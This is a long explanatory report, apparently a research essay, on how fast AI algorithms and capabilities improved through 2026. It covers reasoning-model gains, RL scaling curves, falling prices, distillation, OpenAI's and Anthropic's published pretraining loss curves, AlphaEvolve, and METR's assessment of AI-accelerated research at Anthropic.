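| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
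| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

Methods did not improve between GPT-4o and o3 if improvement is measured by loss. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models, but its score is much lower than o3's.

Measuring by benchmark scores and pretraining compute causes the opposite problem. It counts the whole 22-point rise as the result of better methods, although some of it came from more post-training compute and longer answers. This is hard to correct because, as Epoch AI notes, there is too little public data on post-training compute to estimate its growth.

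### Estimates of a tenfold gain

In 2023, Davidson, Denain and colleagues estimated that techniques applied after pretraining, such as tool use and step-by-step prompting, each usually gave a 5- to 30-fold gain.

Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the gain from reasoning in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025). They fitted a curve to the benchmark scores and pretraining compute of OpenAI's GPT models, then used it to estimate how much pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, it would have needed about 9 times as much. Across several benchmarks and pairs of models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10.

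Ho and Berg also tried to separate the effect of reasoning training from that of longer answers. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, and they treated it as Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training. The two effects were roughly equal, so a tenfold total gain would be about 3.2-fold from each. But even with extended thinking off, the newer model wrote two to three times as many tokens as the older one, so the gain credited to training includes some effect of extra compute per answer. Turning extended thinking on multiplied the tokens by another 10 to 20.

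Later GPT models had better pretraining methods as well as more compute, so the fitted curve probably overstates what compute alone achieves and understates the gain from reasoning. The pairing of models is also partly guesswork, since OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o.

Ho and Berg suggest that reasoning was plausibly a bigger improvement than the Transformer, at least on these benchmarks. This fits the sevenfold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for the Transformer from published models, but not the 352-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated for large training runs.

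The gain also varies between tasks. Ho and Berg found essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks they examined. Reasoning models did little better at writing fiction or at guessing where a photograph was taken, perhaps because such answers are harder to score automatically or because companies put less effort into these tasks.

### Scaling curves for reinforcement learning

Khatri and colleagues looked for a way to compare reinforcement learning methods without running each one at full scale. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, and measured the share of 1,000 held-out problems it solved. They describe this pass rate R as a function of compute C:

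$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here R₀ is the pass rate before training, A is the ceiling that the method approaches, C_mid is the compute at which it has made half of its total gain, and B is the steepness of the curve.

Suppose two methods both start at 30% and have B = 1. The old one has a ceiling of 50% and a C_mid of 1,000 GPU-hours, and the new one has a ceiling of 60% and a C_mid of 4,000.

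| Pass rate required | Old method (GPU-hours) | New method (GPU-hours) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 3,000 | 4,000 | 0.75 |
| 49% | 19,000 | 6,900 | 2.8 |
| 55% | Cannot reach it | 20,000 | Unbounded |

A short experiment would reject the new method. As with AlexNet, no single number describes the gain.

In the real experiments, computing the model's last layer with 32-bit numbers raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Without this change, the chips that generate the answers and the chips that train on them calculate slightly different probabilities, and training is very sensitive to the mismatch. Most of the other popular changes mainly affected how quickly the model approached its ceiling. One let the chips generate answers continuously instead of waiting for each update, which saves GPU-hours by reducing idle time but wouldn't save FLOP.

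Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve with a ceiling to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a long run and correctly predicted the results up to 100,000. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that results usually level off only at far more compute than most researchers can afford. A formula with no ceiling, in which the pass rate rises steadily with the logarithm of compute, fitted its data about as well. Both formulas predicted mathematics results reliably up to twice the compute used to fit them, but were less reliable for coding and planning. Estimated ceilings are therefore less certain than short-range predictions.

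### Whether progress sped up in 2024

If reasoning was a large improvement, AI capabilities should have started to rise faster when reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this by fitting eight kinds of curve to each of four capability measures and checking how well the curves predicted the results of later models. For three of these measures, the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests, the best description was one line for reasoning models and another for all other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

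The fourth measure, based on a programming test called WeirdML V2, showed no change. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and companies have not focused on these conditions in reinforcement learning. But this measure covers only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so it could miss a real change. The other three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and progress in other skills may not have sped up as much.

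The timing is also uncertain. Another analysis by Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in its index to April 2024, five months before o1-preview. A sudden jump when o1-preview came out in September could have shifted the estimated date earlier, but reasoning may not be the only cause.

The forum comment *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models, and that Anthropic's best models showed a similar acceleration only in late 2025. It suggests that this second acceleration may have come from the same improvement, large-scale reinforcement learning, reaching Anthropic later. Many people instead attribute it to AI agents helping with research.

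In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov (2026) estimated how much progress comes from outside pretraining. Ivanov predicted the capability scores of 19 open reasoning models from their release dates and the perplexity of their base models. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the rate at which the best open models improved overall (95% interval 35 to 75%). This estimate includes gains from both longer answers and better training, and it may not apply to the leading closed models.

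### The price of a fixed capability

Another way to measure progress is to track what users pay to reach a given score. This price includes the compute used for each answer, which training figures leave out, but it also falls when chips get cheaper or profit margins shrink.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the price of running each model on a benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens it used by the price per token. Counting tokens matters for reasoning models because if the price per token falls tenfold but a new model writes five times as many tokens, the price of the task only halves. They found that between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of achieving a given score fell about 5- to 10-fold a year among models that offered the best score for their price.

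To remove profit margins, they looked separately at open-weight models, which any company can host and which should therefore sell for close to what they cost to run. They then divided the price decline by the improvement in hardware:

| | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly fall in price, all models | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Yearly fall in price, open-weight models | 4.6 | 4.7 |
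| Part attributed to margins | 1.15 | 2.5 |
| Part attributed to hardware | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Part attributed to algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 90% interval for algorithms | 1.5 to 6.8 | 1.4 to 7.9 |

Multiplying the three parts together gives the fall for all models. The hardware figure is probably a little high because it treats a 30% yearly improvement in performance per dollar as a 30% fall in cost. Using a factor of 1.3 instead would raise the gain from algorithms to about 3.5.

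The choice of models matters more. When Gundlach and colleagues included open-weight models that were not the best value, they found that the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than better hardware alone would explain. Price declines also ranged from 1.7-fold a year for the lowest scores to 31-fold for the highest. On a test of repairing software, the data were too sparse to show whether there had been any progress.

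Earlier studies found larger declines, up to 1,000-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the difference partly to those studies' use of prices per token and partly to their inclusion of 2023, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. In October 2026, Tadepalli combined estimates of efficiency progress and gave half the total weight to the threefold rate from algorithms, because the simulation depends on the cost of running AI researchers rather than the cost of training them.

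The price of reaching a given score fell, but the cost of running the best available model on these tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. Scores on GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast at constant cost.

### What distillation leaves out

A distilled model such as DistilBERT looks very efficient because its training compute doesn't include that of the larger model it learned from. Suppose a company trains a teacher model with 1e25 FLOP and distils it into an equally capable student with 3e23 FLOP. The student alone took 33 times less compute to train than the teacher, but the two together took 1.03e25 FLOP, so the company has saved no training compute. If it distils ten such students from the same teacher, each student's share of the total is 1.3e24 FLOP, about 8 times less than the teacher's training compute.

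The gain of 33 is the relevant one for catch-up progress, but a developer at the frontier has no better model to copy, so it has to run the whole process itself.

Distillation can also distort comparisons between models from the same company. DeepSeek-V3 was trained partly on outputs from an early version of R1, which DeepSeek had built on an older model. V3 therefore already had some of the gain from reasoning training, and comparing it with the final R1 would understate that gain.

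### How reasoning training spread

R1 came out about four months after o1-preview. Epoch AI's list of models dates Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking to a day after R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet to February 2025, and Alibaba's Qwen3 to April. The method therefore spread much faster than the Transformer, which took 28 months to get from Google's paper to Google's search engine. However, several companies may have been working on reasoning before o1.

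OpenAI had shown that the approach worked, but had not published its method. Even so, the result was valuable to rivals because they now knew that an expensive experiment was likely to succeed. That probably explains much of the timing, but DeepSeek already had some of the necessary parts, including GRPO, which it had published in early 2024, before o1-preview. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek said it tried reinforcement learning alone because its earlier work had relied on training examples that took a long time to gather.

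The evidence that the method spread through publication is stronger, because later work cites and reuses it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls R1's training process the de facto reference for this kind of reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues started from a version of GRPO and added published improvements from companies such as MiniMax. DeepSeek also described approaches that failed, which could save other developers from repeating them.

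Researchers who change employers can take unpublished details with them, such as which settings keep a long training run stable. These moves may have mattered a lot among the American companies, but outsiders can rarely trace a technique to a particular hire.

Developers can also copy reasoning ability through distillation. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, 2026). Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique (Reuters, 2026, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*). One US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

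R1-Zero is evidence that a company can train a model to reason without using a rival's worked solutions, although its pretraining text may have included other models' answers. It doesn't show how much distillation contributed to later Chinese models. A developer could also distill a stronger model first and then improve the result with reinforcement learning.

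## OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026: published loss curves and AI-run research

Outsiders usually have to guess how much compute the leading companies use and how good their methods are. But in late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published the pretraining losses of their successive models, and Anthropic let METR study internal data on how fast its models were improving. By then AI systems were doing part of the research, which gave new methods another way to come into use.

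### OpenAI's loss curve

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that AI models get most of their intelligence from learning to compress data, and that developers should therefore compare models by perplexity. Prediction and compression are equivalent because a program can store likely tokens in short codes. A token takes one bit if the model gave it a probability of 1/2, and three bits if the probability was 1/8. The average number of bits per token is the loss divided by ln 2.

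Pachocki gives the losses of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured them all on the same text, which came from its own codebase and which it had kept out of the training data. These are some of the values, mostly from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026):

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 1.43 |
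| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 1.31 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.88 | 2.41 | 1.27 |
| The model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 1.10 |

Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR researchers Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two connected straight lines to the losses, leaving out an unreleased OpenAI model. The fitted loss falls by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give ratios from about 4 to 10, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on the Swedish news site Techkoll.

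The ratio is this high partly because OpenAI's loss had hardly moved for years. The loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, about as much as the fitted line falls from 2022 to early 2026. Over the next two years, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, it fell by only 0.03. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) takes the curve as evidence against the common view that pretraining had stopped improving. The data support his reading for 2026, but the small drop after GPT-4 also shows why people held the common view in 2024.

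### From loss to effective compute

The curve doesn't measure algorithmic progress, because OpenAI changed its compute, data and methods from one model to the next. Even the combined effect of all three is hard to work out from the loss. Suppose the reducible loss R, the part above the irreducible level, shrinks as effective compute to the power −a. If the logarithm of effective compute grows at a rate g per year, then

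$$\text{yearly fall in loss} = a \times R \times g$$

If g is constant, the fall slows as R shrinks. Standard scaling laws would therefore predict a flattening curve, which makes the steepening in 2026 more surprising than it would be if they predicted a straight line.

Converting the slopes into growth rates requires a and the irreducible loss for OpenAI's code. The next table assumes that a is 0.1 and the current loss is 0.9, and tries three invented values for the irreducible loss:

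| Irreducible loss | Yearly growth of effective compute before the break | After the break |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3-fold | 7-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.7-fold | 49-fold |
| 0.7 | 3-fold | 2,400-fold |

The same two slopes can therefore mean very different things. A growth rate for effective compute would also include growth in actual compute. If OpenAI's training compute grew 5-fold a year after the break, for example, better data and methods would account for the remaining factor of 10 in the middle row.

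### Possible causes of the break

OpenAI may simply have trained much larger models in 2026. Knowing the compute used for each model would make it possible to work out how much this contributed, but a more direct test would be to train small models with the 2024, 2025 and 2026 recipes, using the same compute for each. If the newer recipes did no better, most of the drop in loss would have come from scale, although a small test would not detect methods that help only in large runs.

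In *gw's Shortform*, forum user gw (2026) thinks larger runs coincided with a backlog of research. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years while its researchers kept finding improvements. The curve bends at almost exactly the time of Spud, the code name of a model from about March 2026 that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw estimates that five to six months passed between Spud and the pretraining behind GPT-6.2 Astra. The largest runs usually take three to four months, so OpenAI had time to scale up further with compute it had not been using for pretraining. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this explanation, but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat" and criticizes METR for leaving it out.

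The backlog explanation is a good null hypothesis, and researchers can test it against later models. If OpenAI was using up a backlog, the curve should flatten again once the backlog and the spare compute are gone.

Better training data could also explain the improvement. In small experiments with public datasets, Patel and Han found that data mattered more than model design. OpenAI's published curve covers only code. If the company mainly added more and better code to its training text, the same models should improve less on news articles or novels. Losses on several kinds of text would show whether they did.

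AI assistance probably explains less of the break than of what followed. A model finished in March 2026 depends on research from the previous months and years, when AI agents were much weaker. If AI assistance is now the main cause, the loss should keep falling quickly after the backlog runs out, and other companies with similar agents should see the same. Pachocki thinks AI could bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

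The break could also be an artefact of a small test set or of a change in the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Suppose a model's total loss on a 1,000-token text is 900, an average of 0.90 per token. If a new tokenizer splits the same text into 1,200 tokens and the total stays at 900, the average falls to 0.75 although the model predicts the text no better. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead avoids this problem.

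A single change of tokenizer would probably cause one sudden step rather than a steady decline over several models. A small test set could exaggerate the trend if its files suited the newer models, for instance by resembling AI-written code that later appeared in the training data. Repeating the measurement on a second, larger sample would help rule this out.

### Why benchmark scores did not speed up with the loss

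Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own capability index changed its trend at the time corresponding to OpenAI's lower losses, according to a METR note of 5 December reported by Techkoll. If the lower losses made OpenAI's models more capable, benchmark scores should also have started to rise faster. METR had used its index two days before OpenAI published its losses, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

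The note's authors suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens. Both indices let models write at length, so a model that makes better use of long reasoning can score higher than another with the same pretraining loss. They think the balance between gains from lower pretraining loss and gains from better use of output tokens has changed over time at OpenAI.

This could combine two uneven trends into a straight trend in scores. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's loss barely fell, but reasoning training raised scores quickly, as in the jump from GPT-4o to o3. In 2026 the loss fell quickly, and reasoning may have added less. METR presents this as a hypothesis in a note, and it reviews notes less thoroughly than reports. Scores for all 13 models at several fixed limits on output length would make the hypothesis easier to test. If it is right, scores for short answers should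 follow the loss more closely and show a break in 2026.

A simpler possibility is that benchmark indices tend towards straight lines. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum user who redrew METR's graphs notes that people design new benchmarks in response to the latest models, and developers train models in response to benchmarks. An index built from these benchmarks could hide a real change in the pace of progress.

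### Anthropic's curve and Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied to OpenAI on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included Anthropic's own loss curve. METR added the curve to its analysis the same week. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because it had kept falling in the years before. The companies used different test texts, so nobody can tell from the curves which company has the lower loss.

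Comparing the two curves makes some explanations less likely. A fault in OpenAI's test set could not have affected Anthropic's figures, and Anthropic's steadier decline fits gw's view that OpenAI had an unusual backlog. If both companies sped up modestly, a shared cause such as AI assistance or better data would be possible, but the evidence that Anthropic's trend changed is weak.

Kaplan also made some statements about compute that outsiders had been unable to confirm. He said that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. He also said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 1e26 FLOP to train, including some that were the most capable available when they came out, and that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high.

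If outsiders overestimated the compute of recent models but not of older ones, their estimates of algorithmic progress are too low. A regulator relying on a threshold of 1e26 FLOP would also have missed some of the most capable models of 2026.

Kaplan's statement seems to conflict with the finding by Mertens and colleagues that more compute was enough to explain the improvement from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5. Their data ended in March 2025, before most of the gains from large-scale reinforcement learning. Kaplan has much better data on Anthropic's models but is describing only those models. "Algorithmic progress" in the usual broad sense also includes better training data. Checking Kaplan's claim independently would require each model's compute, loss and benchmark score.

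Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is consistent with the training runs being small, because a company can use far more compute on experiments than on any one model's final run.

Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only after reaching a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Ivanov estimates that a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress, if results from open models also hold for closed ones.

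Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool, because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but there are objections to using it as a limit. Reinforcement learning at large scale greatly raised Anthropic's benchmark scores but hardly changed the loss, so loss misses much of what makes models capable. Companies could also game the measure, for example by leaving out training text that resembles the test, so that the measured loss stays above the limit while the model improves at everything else. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes a further objection, that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and would give them time to find better training methods.

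### How AlphaEvolve finds improvements

The clearest public examples of AI-found methods in working systems come from Google. Alexander Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the system behind them in *AlphaEvolve* (2025). It combines language models with automatic tests:

1. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes an evaluator that gives any version of the program a score.
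2. AlphaEvolve takes a program from its database and puts it into a prompt, along with other earlier versions and their scores.
3. Google's Gemini models propose changes to the marked code. A faster model supplies many proposals, and a stronger one supplies fewer but better ones.
4. The evaluator runs the changed program. It can start with cheap tests, so that bad proposals fail early.
5. AlphaEvolve adds promising versions to the database and starts again from step 2.

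Fishtest and AlphaEvolve both use measurements to decide whether a change is an improvement. Fishtest compares each proposal with a single current version of Stockfish, while AlphaEvolve keeps a varied collection of programs and can build on one that is not yet the best. This lets it make changes that improve the result only after several steps.

Google used it on several of its own systems:

| System | What AlphaEvolve changed | Result |
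|---|---|---|
| Data centres | The rule for assigning jobs to machines | Recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources on average |
| Gemini training | How a large matrix multiplication is split into blocks | Operation 23% faster, total training time 1% lower |
| FlashAttention on graphics chips | Low-level code | Up to 32.5% faster |
| Google's AI chips | An arithmetic circuit | Removed unnecessary bits |

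The gain for Gemini is small because the operation takes up little of the training time. Running the operation 23% faster cuts its time by 19%. Since total training time fell by only 1%, the operation must have accounted for about 5% of the total.

The new rule for data centres was a short function that engineers could read. They preferred it to a neural network, which would have been harder to understand, debug and deploy. AlphaEvolve tested candidate rules in a simulator with records of past workloads. Engineers then checked the best one on more recent workloads before deploying it, and by May 2025 it had been running for more than a year.

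AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than applying Strassen's 1969 method twice. Applied recursively to blocks of larger matrices, the new method lowers the exponent only from 2.807 to 2.793. The result is remarkable mathematically, but the savings in the table came from much more ordinary changes.

None of the changes in the table reduces the FLOP needed to reach a given loss, so most of the measures in the earlier sections would miss them. Like FlashAttention, they were easy to adopt because each replaced one component with a faster one that did the same job.

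AlphaEvolve needs an evaluator that is quick, automatic and hard to cheat. Timing a matrix multiplication takes a fraction of a second, but testing a new way to pretrain a large model can take weeks on thousands of chips. An evaluator that used small models would select methods that work well in small models, whether or not they work well in large ones. The agents in the nanoGPT contest had the same problem.

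### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR looked for the effect of AI assistance across a whole company in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR carried out the assessment. METR staffed the project with the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time researchers, who worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 employees. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

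The researchers saw internal data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and the training compute for each, as well as scores for unreleased models. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or to the unreleased models themselves.

Their main public measure was AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. They compared how quickly the scores rose before and after October 2025:

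| Analysis | Rate after October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The estimate falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies may tune their models more to benchmarks.

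The scores include the effects of larger training runs, more reinforcement learning and longer answers, none of which was held fixed, so they don't measure a compute-equivalent gain. METR is confident, however, that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration.

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors probably influenced the initial speed-up in late 2025. AI systems could not yet make highly significant contributions on their own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". So most of the claimed help comes from making human researchers faster.

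### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Researchers must work more than twice as fast to double the rate of progress. Cotra (2026), who did not work on the assessment, estimates how much faster they must work in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

The first step allows for training compute, which kept growing at its old rate. Suppose it had supplied a share s of the growth in effective compute, on a logarithmic scale. For total growth to double, the part from better methods must speed up by a factor of

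$$\frac{2-s}{1-s}$$

This gives 2.5 if compute accounted for a third of the growth and 3 if it accounted for half, which matches Cotra's range of about 2.5 to 3. Cotra widens the range to 2 to 3 because METR's figures are uncertain.

The second step accounts for the compute that experiments need. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, research output grows with the square root of labour, so multiplying output by 2 to 3 takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about 10 times because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported a factor of about 12.

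The agreement is encouraging, but it is weak evidence because each step rests on an assumption that could easily be wrong. If Kaplan is right that algorithmic progress has dominated, s is small. If s is 0.2, methods would have to improve only 2.25 times as fast, which takes about five times as much labour before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa gives a much more cautious estimate. Anthropic had reported that contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI, and Kwa argues from this that coding agents alone made individual researchers more than twice as productive.

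The assessment is also evidence about whether a shortage of compute for experiments holds research back. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says it counts against the most extreme view, that extra labour barely helps unless compute growth also speeds up. The assessment doesn't test the more moderate view that compute will limit the speed-up to several times today's pace. It also doesn't show how much progress would remain if training runs stopped growing and researchers could no longer benefit from methods that work only at new scales.

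### The redacted evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment. METR says the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, with the aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and METR's analysis of specific bottlenecks. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety work before METR had reached a conclusion.

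Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the most important question, how much of the acceleration came from AI. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about them. One Anthropic researcher favoured an explanation that did not involve AI, but that explanation is redacted.

In its companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI-driven research.

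### Late reasoning training as a rival explanation

nostalgebraist doubts that AI assistance caused the acceleration, and suggests that the reasoning training that sped up OpenAI's progress in 2024 reached Anthropic only in late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration across the industry, the best available models should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company sped up once, by a factor of about two. Anthropic had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either change, so the same doubling was enough to put it ahead. Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to coding agents, which were too weak in 2024.

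This reading fits the public scores well and explains why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers. It is also compatible with METR's belief that non-AI factors influenced the change in late 2025. But METR reached a different view of the later period based on internal evidence that outsiders cannot evaluate.

The loss curves can help compare the explanations because reinforcement learning hardly changes the pretraining loss. The late arrival of reasoning training therefore can't explain a faster fall in Anthropic's loss. If that fall is real, it has another cause, which could be AI assistance but could also be a larger model or better data.

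Larger models are a particular concern because in 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a family of models above its previous largest, Opus. Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the scores of public models could show a single jump with Mythos and no other change in pace. Adding the unreleased models makes a single jump less plausible and raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. In one of dprkay's versions of the graph, a jump with Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep fits quite well. dprkay suspects that the current rate is about double the old one but was closer to 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026. Hiring may also have contributed, since two of the 11 researchers quoted in the assessment called it the biggest factor or one of the biggest.

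Future scores should make it easier to distinguish between the two main explanations. If a late switch to reasoning training is the main cause, the slope should change once and then stay constant. If AI assistance is the main cause, better models should speed up the researchers further, and the slope should keep rising unless limited compute or a shortage of easy ideas prevents it.

### How a change enters a large training run

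Companies don't publish their rules for accepting a new method, but interviews and technical reports give some idea of the process. In a discussion that OpenAI published in April 2025, members of the GPT-4.5 team said they started from a configuration they knew worked and added changes gradually. They ran large trials before the main run and wanted each gain to persist as the models grew. According to Weights & Biases, which makes experiment-tracking software, the team relied on loss and perplexity more than on benchmark scores. Loss is less noisy, and small improvements in it can greatly change what a model can do.

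The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how DeepSeek tested doing most of its training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which is faster than using 16-bit numbers but less accurate. DeepSeek first trained two smaller models this way, with about 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, on roughly a trillion tokens each. The loss stayed within 0.25% of that of the 16-bit versions, and DeepSeek then used the method for V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Since the purpose was to save time, the method only had to avoid raising the loss noticeably. Moonshot followed a similar sequence with Muon, using it first in small comparisons, then in Moonlight, and then in Kimi K2.

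Once the main run begins, a company can't easily change the network design or most other basic choices, so a good idea may have to wait for the next run. If gw is right about Spud, some of OpenAI's ideas waited up to two years. Changes to post-training can reach users sooner, because a company can apply them to a model it has already pretrained. dprkay guesses that progress in pretraining takes three to six months longer to show up in released models.

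AI agents can speed up research by proposing changes, writing the code and running many small experiments at once, but the large trials still take weeks of computing. As the number of promising ideas grows, choosing which ones to test at scale becomes more important. METR saw no sign of a significant bottleneck in the next 12 months but was not confident, and Anthropic redacted the details.
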